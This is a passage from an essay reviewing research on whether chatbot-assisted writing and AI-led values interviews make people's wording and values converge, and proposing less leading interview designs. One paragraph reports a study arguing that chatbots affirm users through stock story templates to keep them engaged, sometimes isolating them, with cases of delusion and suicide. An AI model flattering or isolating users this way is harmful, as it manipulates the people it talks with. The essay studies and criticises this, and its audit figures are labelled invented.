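Participants mostly kept their own choice of subject, though. The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but only 5 of the 36 Indian participants who saw suggestions wrote about it, almost the same share as the 3 of 24 who wrote without them. Sushi was the subject of three essays by people who saw suggestions and none by people who didn't, but with numbers this small, that difference may be due to chance.

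These results show that texts become more alike when people write them with the same model. Part of the similarity comes from text the model supplied, which made up an average of 53% of Indian participants' essays and 42% of Americans'. The results don't show how the participants would have written the next day without the model. The significance tests also overstate the certainty of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54, because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as separate observations when only 118 people wrote them.

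After writing, participants filled in a short version of Schwartz's values survey. Indians and Americans differed on eight of the ten values. The researchers took this as confirmation that the two groups were culturally distinct. They did not use the survey to test whether people who had written with AI held more similar values than those who hadn't, so the study is not evidence that anyone's values changed.

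People's wording may converge only when the model's text goes directly into their own. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on advice, each chatbot gave nearly the same replies to different people discussing the same dilemma. The replies had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the participants' messages. Participants borrowed some of the chatbots' language, but pasting was disabled, so they had to type their advice themselves, and the researchers detected no convergence in what they wrote.

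### The same explanation and the same plot

People who ask a chatbot about themselves may receive similar explanations even when they use different words. *Why do I flake at the last minute?* (2025) examines such exchanges in two large collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. According to the paper, these conversations reflect and reproduce "neoliberal" ways of talking about emotional regulation and personal responsibility, which treat a person's difficulties as hers to manage. Someone who keeps cancelling on friends at the last minute might learn to attribute this to poor planning or a fear of disappointing people, when she could equally have attributed it to a job that changes her shifts at a day's notice.

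If many people learn to explain themselves this way, their ideas become more alike, and their values could too. The teacher might come to think that she should have managed her stress better, and overlook her objection to how the school treats its head. But anyone who asks the question in the paper's title already assumes that they are at fault, so the user may have been using the vocabulary of responsibility before she talked to the chatbot. Self-help books and well-meaning friends use it too. To show that chatbots make people's explanations more alike, researchers would have to compare how people explain themselves before and after such conversations, or with and without them.

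Chatbots may also fit people's lives into the same few stories. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of narrative in chatbot dialogues, discusses "masterplots", story templates that recur throughout a culture. It argues that chatbots combine these templates with the role of an intelligent, reliable character to affirm users and keep them engaged, and sometimes to isolate them from other people.

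In one familiar plot, a hero turns down status to stay true to a calling. Suppose three teachers each refuse a headship, the first to be present with her pupils, the second because she dislikes leaving people halfway through something, and the third because her mother is ill. The plot would fit the first two and, with a little effort, the third. A chatbot that told all three this story would give them the same flattering reason for what they did.

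The study's cases range from a journalist's unsettling experiment to users who had delusions or killed themselves after long conversations. Such cases can show how a conversation comes to follow a stock plot, but not how often this happens to people deciding about a job. People also told stories about callings long before chatbots existed, and a stock plot makes people more alike only if they would otherwise have told more varied stories.

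### What a sample of 200 could miss

Only Rahman and colleagues directly tested whether people's values converged. All three chatbots shifted people towards personal priorities, in directions that differed by only about 10 degrees on Schwartz's circle. The researchers then measured how far each participant's ratings were from the average of the others in the same group.

They separated this distance into direction and magnitude. Suppose Ana rates achievement two points above her own average and tradition two points below it, while Ben rates them half a point above and half a point below his. Their priorities have the same direction, because both put achievement ahead of tradition, but Ana's have a greater magnitude. People whose directions converge come to put the same things first, while those whose magnitudes converge only become more alike in how far they rank one thing above another.

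The researchers found no convergence in direction. Just after the conversation, the chatbot groups' directions had spread out slightly compared with those of the control group. By the next task, magnitudes had converged relative to the control group, by 39% of their original spread. This convergence is hard to interpret, partly because it appeared when the shift in values had largely gone. When the researchers compared whole profiles, about half of the difference came from the control group, whose members had become less alike.

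A sample large enough to detect a shift may be too small to detect convergence, because estimating a spread precisely takes more people than estimating an average. With 50 people in each group, an estimate of the standard deviation can easily be off by 20% in either direction. On the circle, where the four broad values are 90 degrees apart, the spread in direction fell by 5.2 degrees relative to the control group, but the experiment could reliably detect only a change of 22.8 degrees or more. It would have missed a real convergence of 15 degrees more than half the time.

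The experiment may also have missed some convergence, because everyone in the control group with the same dilemma read the same AI-written passage. If that passage made people as alike as the live conversations did, the comparison would show no difference. All the participants came from one country, so the experiment couldn't detect the kind of convergence between countries that Agarwal and colleagues found in writing. Scores on four broad values also couldn't show whether people had come to mean the same thing by "caring for others".

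### How 500 people ended up with 85 values

Differences between people can also disappear after they have spoken, when somebody summarises what they said. Moral Graph Elicitation does this before participants see their cards. An appendix by Klingefjord and colleagues describes the procedure:

1. After the interview, the system drafts a card for the participant but doesn't show it to her.
2. It searches a pool of existing cards for any with similar attentional policies, ignoring their titles and instructions.
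3. A language model judges whether one of these expresses the same value.
4. If so, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents her. If not, her own card joins the pool.

The instructions for the third step allow the model to merge two cards only if people following either one would pay attention to exactly the same things. The cards must be about equally detailed, and each author must feel that the other's card fully captures what she cares about. Both authors must also see any remaining difference as an oversight they would want to correct.

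But the model has to guess what the participants would say. The second participant can comment on the shared card, but she doesn't see her own draft beside it, and nobody asks the first participant whether the two of them mean the same thing. Suppose the pool contains a card that mentions "moments when a child is about to give up", and another teacher's draft mentions "moments when a child has given up and hopes nobody will notice". These are similar enough to look like the same thing, but the second teacher watches the quiet children at the back, and the shared card wouldn't lead anyone to do that.

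The result also depends on who takes part first. If the second teacher had taken part a day earlier, her wording would have been in the pool, and the first teacher would have seen a card about quiet children.

About 485 of the 500 participants reached a card, so on average nearly six people shared each of the 85 values. There may have been only about 85 distinct values to begin with, since everyone answered one of three questions. When asked, 95% of participants said the shared card represented them well. This is some evidence that the merging did little harm, but participants could not notice the loss of a detail they had never seen in writing. A better test would show participants their own draft and the shared card, unlabelled, and ask which fits better and what the other leaves out.

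Klingefjord and colleagues had good reason to merge cards, since they wanted to know which values people share, and participants can't vote usefully on 485 cards that differ by a phrase. But they could have kept each person's card for her own use and merged copies for the vote. Instead, each participant endorsed the shared wording as a statement of what she cares about. If Taylor is right that the wording partly makes the value, merging may have made the participants themselves more alike, as well as their records.

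### One interviewer for 80,508 people

Anthropic has used Claude to interview far more people, though about AI rather than about their values in general. In a report on an initial test with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic (2025) explains how researchers plan a study with its tool, Anthropic Interviewer. They give Claude a goal, their hypotheses about the group and advice on good interviewing, and Claude drafts questions and a conversation plan for them to edit. All the interviews in a study then follow the same plan, with room for tangents. Anthropic says Claude adapts its follow-up questions to each answer and conducts the interview in the participant's own language.

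The largest study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, reports on a week of interviews in December 2025 with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. One set question was what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Many began with productivity at work, and Claude then asked what achieving this would make possible for them. In reply, some who had wanted help with e-mails said they wanted more time with their families. This follow-up question can bring out a value behind a practical wish, but it also suggests to everyone that such a wish must have something deeper behind it.

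Other copies of Claude then sorted the answers, assigning each person's main wish to one of nine categories. The largest was "professional excellence", with 18.8% of people. A healthcare worker in that category said they had more patience for the nurses now that AI had taken over paperwork. A Danish manager who hoped to get back "undivided attention" is under "life management", and a Mexican software engineer who can now leave work on time to play with the children is under "time freedom". All three seem to care about being there for other people, which is close to what the teacher cares about, but they are in different categories. "Personal transformation" combines people who want help with their mental health and people who want a romance with an AI.

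The sorting rules also affect how varied people appear. Claude recorded only one main hope per person but every worry the person expressed, an average of 2.3. Anthropic concludes that people's hopes mostly come from a few basic desires and that their worries are more varied. That may be true, but a person with three hopes and three worries would be counted once for hopes and three times for worries.

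Sorting the interviews into categories couldn't change what participants thought, since they had already finished talking. Anthropic also published many of their remarks alongside the percentages, including one from a person in Colombia who was glad to have cooked with their mother on a Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. The categories could affect users later, because the company says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. If it designs for nine wishes, Claude may be best at helping with those nine.

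Using one interviewer for everybody creates a further problem that a larger sample doesn't solve. Survey researchers have long known that people who speak to the same interviewer tend to give slightly more similar answers than people who speak to different ones. If the choice of interviewer accounts for a share ρ of the variation in answers, *n* people with the same interviewer provide only as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) people with separate interviewers. For 80,508 people and a ρ of 1%, that is about 100 people. Nobody knows what ρ is for Claude, and it may differ between questions. Researchers could estimate it by having several quite different interviewers, including humans, put the same questions to randomly chosen groups.

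### When shared words help

Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for a simplified value taking over from a person's own. It is one reason to worry that people's values will come to sound alike. A ready-made value has to suit many people, so it leaves out what was particular to one person's version. If a teacher who cared most about seeing people through to the end of something adopted a stock sentence about being present with pupils, it could lead her to turn down a job training new teachers that she might have loved.

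Others lose something too. If every teacher at the school explains what matters in the same terms, the staff may never hear from a colleague who thinks some children need to be left alone for a while.

However, similar wording is an unreliable sign of value capture. If Monti is right that chatbots can capture values by fitting their language to each person, ten thousand teachers could each receive a different sentence and let it replace their own judgement. A measure of similarity would not detect this. Teachers may also describe their values alike because they already share them, since most people who choose to teach probably do care about children.

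A common vocabulary also has benefits. The teacher can discuss being present with the governors, or learn from a colleague who has thought about it for longer, only if they know the word too. In the trial by Klingefjord and colleagues, where participants read one another's values in a common format, 70.3% agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% reported gaining respect for the other participants. These are self-reports, and GPT-4 had written the cards and stories participants read, but people who had each described their values in a private language would have found it much harder to compare them.

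Shared words therefore help most when people use them to compare what they mean and can still change the words. For example, friends who know all three values cards for honesty can use the common word and then say which kind they want. Shared words are more likely to displace a person's own values when she gets them as a finished summary at the end of her thinking, and then consults the summary instead of the experience behind it. A Japanese student in Anthropic's study seems to have felt something like this, saying that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion".

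It also matters whose words become the common ones. Neighbours who talk for years may each pick up the other's expressions, but in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Indian writers moved further towards American writing than Americans moved towards theirs, so the common style was mostly American. The Indian writers also had to correct the suggestions in more of their texts. An American reader might understand the essay about Diwali more easily with the goddess left out, but would learn less about what the festival means to the person who wrote it.

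## Designing interviews that steer less

How far an interview about values steers people depends on several design choices, including whether the person or the AI writes first. Some of the Indian writers, for example, might have put more of the festival into their essays if they had described it before the first suggestion appeared. The relevant experiments are mostly about essays, stories and opinions, so they can suggest good interview designs but can't show that they work.

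### Writing before the chatbot does

A chatbot that opens the conversation also chooses its subject. Suppose the teacher instead starts by writing a page about the headship. She mentions the budget meetings, her mother's illness, the salary and the boy in whatever order they occur to her, so all four are on the page before the chatbot asks about any one of them.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested at which stage of writing one person's contribution does most to keep texts varied. Each story was planned, drafted, then reviewed and revised twice. AI systems working alone wrote stories that readers found more creative than people's, but the stories resembled one another more. Variety rose most when a person took over either the planning or the revising. Human revision made the stories less creative, but human planning added variety without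 that loss, and the variety lasted through every later AI stage. The AI systems tended to keep and elaborate what they received, which may be why it lasted.

Correcting the AI's draft afterward seems to do less to limit its influence. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), the AI's first drafts were 43% more similar to one another in meaning than the versions people submitted, so people changed a good deal. Even so, their final texts were more alike than texts written without AI. Bhat and colleagues found that writers who reworded a suggestion often kept its framing.

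Writing first has its own risks. The teacher might write only that the job looked stressful, and a chatbot that tends to agree with her would ask nothing more. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a survey of conversational designs, describes a system that makes users commit to a position before it shows them counterarguments. That protects views people already have, but it could harden ones they are still forming. It is safer to ask the teacher to describe what happened first and to say what she values later. People who freeze at an empty page could record themselves talking.

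### Showing people the system's values

General warnings that an AI system is biased have had little effect in experiments. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave participants more specific information by showing them bar charts of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The 149 participants, about half in India and half in the United States, then wrote two short texts with autocomplete.

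The AI supplied 36.4% of the text for people who saw no charts, compared with 23.8% for people who saw them before doing anything else. The second group's essays were also less alike, with an average similarity of 0.46 compared with 0.53, and more of them included personal details, such as a family's secret cornbread recipe.

Two other groups first answered the same 15 questions about themselves. One then saw the AI's charts, and the other saw its own answers beside the AI's. Neither group relied on the AI significantly less than people who saw nothing. The reported 20% reduction is an average over all three groups, and only the remaining group's result was statistically significant. That test treats two essays by the same person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

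The side-by-side comparison failed, which is a concern for values interviews because people in them can hardly avoid thinking about their own values. Gao and colleagues suggest that comparing themselves with the AI may have led participants to see it as a person and trust it more. They also found that most of the autocomplete suggestions were neutral on the values in the charts, so the charts may have worked by reminding people that the system is biased, without telling them much about the direction of the bias. A values interviewer could show similar charts before its first question, though a chart with "family" at the top might itself make the user think of family.

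### Asking about one occasion

A general question like "What matters to you at work?" tends to get a slogan in reply. Interviewers trained in micro-phenomenology, a method for getting detailed descriptions of experience, ask about a single event instead. According to *Toward a phenomenology of taking care*, they look for what the person did, sensed and felt, and set aside generalisations drawn from habit. They also avoid asking "why", because it tends to produce opinions. Such an interviewer would ask the teacher where she was when she decided to turn down the headship, and what she noticed just before.

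Some evidence suggests that this helps people keep track of what they chose. In the original choice-blindness protocol, participants missed 79.6% of the secret swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), but had an expert interviewer help participants describe how they had made some of their choices. For those choices, participants missed only 20% of the swaps. By the 1/(1 + *q*) formula, that raises the chance that an accepted option is genuine from 56% to 83%.

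That is a large improvement, but people may simply remember an option better after spending time describing it. Researchers can also score whether someone detects a swap more easily than whether they recognise a value, because they know what the person picked.

Describing an experience in detail also changes it, as Taylor would agree. *The lived experience of remembering a ‘good’ interview*, which applies the method to itself, calls putting experience into words an intervention and holds that the interview re-enacts an experience without fully recovering it.

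Some researchers have tried to keep the interviewer's expectations from influencing the results. *Neurophenomenology revisited* describes the "double blind interview", in which the interviewer hasn't seen the images that the participant is trying to recall. Designers could similarly withhold the user's saved profile and other people's cards from the interviewing model. The model would then have less basis for assumptions about the user, but it also couldn't detect when a story contradicts one the user told last month.

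Edelman does ask people why they attend to something, to tell their values from instrumental criteria. The two methods are compatible if the interviewer asks "why" last, once the person has described the occasion in enough detail to check her reasons against it. This takes patience, and some people will have nothing suitable to describe. The nurse with four minutes per patient has rarely given unhurried attention, so an interviewer would do better to ask about a time when she wanted to and couldn't.

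### Following up in the person's own words

Clean language, a method that the therapist David Grove developed and that researchers later adapted for interviews, largely avoids paraphrase. Cairns-Lee, Lawley and Tosey (2022), in *Eliciting Interview Data Cleanly Through Minimising Leading Questions*, identify three ways in which questions lead:

- **Introduced content.** The interviewer uses a term that the person hasn't used.
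- **Presupposition.** The question assumes something she hasn't said. "What did you do then?" assumes that she did something, while "And then what happened?" assumes only that something happened. "How did that make you feel?" assumes that an event caused a feeling.
- **Evaluation.** The interviewer expresses approval, surprise or doubt.

In one of their examples of evaluation, an interviewer hears that a teacher has about 100 students and exclaims, "100! Are you able to have a relationship with so many?" The teacher replies that she feels she is an advocate for students and does whatever it takes to get them through. A chatbot might put "advocacy" on her values card, although she may only have been defending herself.

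In another example, from a textbook on interviewing, a girl describes being angry with her grandmother. The interviewer asks what it feels like "that you have to let something out", and she answers that it has to come out. She had said earlier that she knows how to keep her mouth shut, so Cairns-Lee and colleagues suspect she also just goes along with interviewers.

The table applies the three categories to remarks a chatbot might make to the teacher who refused the headship.

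| Chatbot's remark | How it leads | Cleaner alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "What would you have missed?" | Presupposes that she would have missed something | "And when you thought about the job, what happened?" |
| "So you would have felt absent." | Introduces "absent" | "You'd have been in your office while the boy waited in the corridor." |
| "It was brave to say no." | Evaluates her decision | "Is there anything else about saying no?" |
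| "You care about being present with your pupils." | Introduces "present" and a general standard | "You didn't want the stress. What kind of stress?" |

The second alternative is to repeat her words back to her without asking a question, which is called a "clean repeat". Cairns-Lee and colleagues say this lets people hear what they have said and often prompts them to go on.

They also describe a "cleanness rating" that sorts everything an interviewer says into six categories, from classically clean to strongly leading. *Clean Language Interviewing as a Second-Person Method in the Science of Consciousness* (2020) applied it to 19 interviews from five studies and found substantial agreement among raters. Experienced practitioners kept about 90% of their remarks clean, which Cairns-Lee and colleagues offer as a guideline, not a standard. They accept that no interview is free of the interviewer's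 influence.

These figures show that trained people can follow the method and that others can check whether they did, but not that clean questions produce truer answers, since the rating covers only the interviewer's side. The check is attractive for software because a program could flag every substantial word in a chatbot's reply that the user hadn't typed first. Presuppositions would be harder to catch automatically. A chatbot that kept repeating people's words would also irritate many of them. Cairns-Lee and colleagues say the method takes training and an apprenticeship.

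### Motivational interviewing

An interviewer can steer people just by choosing which of their statements to repeat. Counsellors do this openly in motivational interviewing, which the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, at first for people with drinking problems. The counsellor asks open questions and reflects back the client's own reasons to change, known as "change talk", more than the reasons for carrying on. If a man says that he enjoys a drink with friends but missed his daughter's concert, the counsellor repeats the part about the concert. Reviews of trials have generally found that motivational interviewing has small average benefits over no treatment and little advantage over other established treatments.

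The client of such a counsellor usually knows that the conversation is about drinking less, and may have come for that reason. When the counsellor should stay neutral, for instance with someone deciding whether to have a child, Miller and Rollnick instead advise giving equal attention to both sides.

A values interviewer has no agreed direction in which to steer people, so the neutral approach suits it better. It could list the four things on the teacher's page, ask where she would like to start, and then give each a similar number of questions. The interview would be longer, and some of it would be dull. But telling the model to be neutral isn't enough. The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment had instructions not to recommend anything, and people's stated priorities still changed. A designer who wants balance has to count how many questions the system asks about each value.

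### Chatbots that only ask

Some developers don't let the system supply wording at all. The chatbot in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) asks stressed users a series of questions, acknowledges their answers and asks for detail when they are vague, but never offers its own way of seeing the situation. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes a tool for argumentative essays that either highlights flaws or asks questions that help writers find them. Only four people tried the questioning version in a pilot. One said it "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me", and another complained that it had asked a question that the next sentences of the essay answered.

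In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), people revised mathematical problems they had written, with help from either direct advice on wording or Socratic questions. Revision took about twice as long with questions (plausible range 1.3 to 3.3 times). Participants' ratings of their workload did not differ reliably between the two methods, so the extra time may not have felt like a burden.

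However, a chatbot that only asks questions still directs attention. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) lists "Whoever asks the question guides the thinking" among its principles for a writing tutor's questioning mode. There, the principle is a reason for the tutor to keep students on the point, but it is also a reason for caution when a chatbot asks people about their values.

Questions from an AI can also make people less careful about checking what it says next. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions. When it asked clarifying questions first, people felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke a condition the person had stated. They accepted these errors most often when the questions had been about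 the same part of the decision.

So a good interview may make the check that follows it less reliable. After twenty minutes of careful questions about the boy in the corridor, the teacher may approve whatever the card says about pupils. A designer could leave a break before showing her the card, or begin the check by asking her what is wrong with it.

### Drafts that disagree

If the system does offer wording, it should offer versions that lead to different choices. "You care about being present with pupils" and "You value giving pupils your full attention" mean nearly the same thing. "You care about not leaving people halfway" is a real alternative, because it would let the teacher take a post that starts in September. The system could list such consequences under each draft and show the drafts in random order.

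*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) tested an interface that shows the choices behind an AI's answer and the alternatives. Five people each wrote an essay on a philosophical question, such as whether we should fear death, and then revised it. One reversed their answer, another separated two readings of the question, two changed a definition or conclusion, and one added open questions. These changes were substantive, but with five people and no comparison group, we can't tell whether they were improvements. Participants felt that ChatGPT, by contrast, mostly repeated their own ideas back to them.

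Another way to get different drafts is to use different assistants. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people wrote a creative essay and an argumentative one. Some worked alone, some had either ChatGPT or Claude, and some had both in complementary roles. For argumentative essays, one assistant raised counterarguments and the other looked at logic and evidence. The assistants gave short comments instead of writing the text.

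The researchers had a language model extract the main ideas from each essay and measured how similar they were across the 247 people with usable essays. Average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant, and using two seemed to remove it. But the direct comparison between one assistant and two fell just short of significance (p = 0.065), and all these differences are tiny. The two-assistant setup also changed the assistants' roles as well as the number of models, so we don't know which mattered.

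People with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused more often than people with one, and found the help less useful. One person said the pop-up suggestions made them "less sure about my direction". A little doubt may be healthy for someone who is too sure of a flattering sentence, but too much would make her give up.

Using several AI agents may also steer people more. The survey *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites an experiment in which several agents with distinct stances shifted people's opinions on topics such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. The survey treats this as an advantage because users meet more perspectives. But if the aim is to steer less, a bigger shift in each person's opinion is a drawback, even if opinions across the group end up more varied.

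### Making "none of these" easy to say

All the drafts may be wrong, and people don't always say so, even when they notice the mistake at some level. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) measured participants' pupils during choice-blindness experiments and reported evidence of "covert detection", in which people notice a swap but don't mention it. The Argentine voters' lower confidence in altered answers also suggests this.

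A "none of these" button should therefore be as prominent as the drafts, and it shouldn't require a reason. In the trial by Klingefjord and colleagues, nearly everyone ended up with a card. But if the teacher just disliked the stress, the button should let them end the interview without one.

A designer can check whether people use the button when they should. The system tells everyone in advance that one draft may come from somebody else's interview, then sometimes includes such a decoy. If 40% of people accept the decoy, then by the earlier formula a draft with a 50% chance of fitting has a 71% chance once someone accepts it, so acceptance is only weak evidence that a draft fits. The drawback is that someone may like a decoy for its own sake. If the system reveals the decoy afterwards, she can at least consider it as a new idea rather than a description of her.

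### A record of whose words are whose

A finished card reads as if one person wrote it. Months later, the teacher may not remember that "present" came from the chatbot. An invented record for her could look like this:

| Item | Who used it first | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| "the boy in the corridor" | The teacher, before the conversation | Kept |
| "being present" | The chatbot, in one of three drafts | She chose it |
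| "people who depend on me" | The teacher, correcting "your pupils" | Kept |
| Her mother's illness | The teacher, before the conversation | Nobody returned to it |

The last row matters because marking the words on the card can't show what the conversation left out. The record also has to show who used a word first. The woman in the printed interview typed "aligned" herself, but the chatbot had used it first.

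*AnchoredAI* (2025) is the closest test of this kind of design. It studied a writing tool that attaches each AI comment to the passage it concerns. Compared with people who used an ordinary chat window, the tool's users pasted fewer words, changed less of their text and felt more strongly that the writing was theirs. Their revisions were about as good. However, the tool kept the AI's contribution visibly separate while people worked, rather than labelling it afterwards.

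*Nonslop* (Edwards and Togelius, 2026) goes much further with a game that counts a player's original and AI-suggested words as she types, and penalises the AI-suggested ones. The game shows that live counting is feasible but crude, because a player who already had a word in mind breaks the rules if the AI happens to suggest it. A values interview with such a penalty would discourage people from using "present" even where it was the best word available. It is enough to show the person which words the AI suggested and let her decide whether she minds.

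The record should contain only sources, not arguments for the card. Yun and colleagues let users inspect the evidence from the chats behind each inferred topic, but the model's written reasoning also persuaded some users to adopt its view. Gao and colleagues likewise cite research in which explanations of an AI's decisions made people rely on it more.

### Reopening the card

The shift Rahman and colleagues measured had largely faded by the next task, so a card should stay provisional for at least a few days, and no other system should act on it until its owner has confirmed it. When she returns, the interviewer should ask about a recent choice before showing her the card, and then show her all the earlier drafts in a new order. Rahman and colleagues note that just asking people to reflect on their values can change the priorities they report, so this second look can also steer her.

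Comparing the card with the teacher's later choices works best if she has said in advance which choices it rules out. At the first session, she might write that someone who cares about being present would refuse any post that takes her out of the classroom, including the one training new teachers. If she accepts that post in the autumn and is happy in it, either the wording was wrong or she has changed. She would learn much less from refusing another headship at Easter, since every draft of the card implied she would.

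Many people will never return, and those who do probably liked their cards. A developer who reports that 90% of returning users still agree with their cards has therefore learned little about those who didn't return.

### An audit with invented numbers

A developer who has adopted these measures still needs to check whether the interviewer influences what people's cards say. The developer can do this by having several interviewers, built on different models, interview the same people. In a hypothetical test, 200 people each discuss one past decision with two of the interviewers, some weeks apart and in random order. The developer then strips titles and formatting from the cards, measures how similar each person's two cards are in meaning, and averages the results.

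| Pair of cards | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Different people, different interviewers | 0.55 |
| Same person, different interviewers | 0.62 |
| Different people, same interviewer | 0.71 |

The first row is the baseline, the similarity that cards have just because they are all about decisions. Having the same person adds 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07. Having the same interviewer adds 0.71 − 0.55 = 0.16, more than twice as much. In this example, knowing which system conducted the interview would help you guess a card's content more than knowing whose values the card describes.

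A third comparison would help, in which the same interviewer talks to the same person twice. If the two contributions add up, the cards from those two conversations should have a similarity of 0.55 + 0.07 + 0.16 = 0.78. A much higher figure could mean that the interviewer consistently interprets the person in a way that another interviewer wouldn't.

The audit misses any bias that all the interviewers share. If every model nudges people towards achievement, the similarity between different people's cards rises above 0.55, but neither difference has to change. This is a realistic worry, since three companies' chatbots moved Rahman and colleagues' participants in nearly the same direction. To check for a shared bias, the developer could add human interviewers, or cards that people wrote alone. If different people's cards had a similarity of only 0.45 when humans conducted the interviews, the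 models might together be adding 0.10. Human interviewers share assumptions too, so even 0.45 wouldn't show how similar the cards would be without any outside influence.

A chatbot that only repeats what people say first would also do very well on the audit. The teacher would tell two such chatbots that she didn't want the stress, and both would write a card about avoiding stress. Her two cards would match closely and differ from other people's, so the audit would attribute their content to her, although neither chatbot had helped her look beyond her first answer.

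The 0.07 could also be too high if she remembers phrases from the first interview and repeats them in the second. An honest interviewer can also get a low figure for the person if one conversation happens to bring out her concern for her pupils and the other her concern for her mother. Reading a sample of paired cards would help tell these cases apart, as would asking each person which card fits better without saying where each came from.

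### Less steering and less help

Nearly all these measures make the person do more of the work. The teacher writes easily and has the time, so she may enjoy it. Someone else who refused a promotion may type "I just didn't want it", answer three clean questions with "I don't know", and leave no better able to explain his choice. A chatbot that suggested "You care about being present" would have steered him more, but it might also have given him a first way to explain himself to his family.

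The people who rely most on a system's wording may also lose the most when the system withholds it. Without charts, Indian participants in Gao and colleagues' study took 51% of their text from the AI, while Americans took 22%. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, AI help improved the quality of people's essays, whether they had one assistant or two. If Taylor is right that a richer vocabulary allows a richer emotional life, then refusing to suggest words isn't neutral either, because it leaves people with the words they happened to grow up with.

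A reasonable compromise is to offer wording only when somebody is stuck. The man who says "I don't know" could read how several other people explained a similar refusal in their own words, including where they disagreed, and say which of them he resembles least. He would still be borrowing language, as everyone does, but from several people who had reasons for choosing it.

How much help is acceptable also depends on what the card is for. If he only wants something to think about on the way home, a ready-made sentence does little harm, and he can drop it tomorrow. If his employer's software will use the card to decide which jobs to offer him, the slower interview is worth the trouble, and he should be able to leave the card blank.
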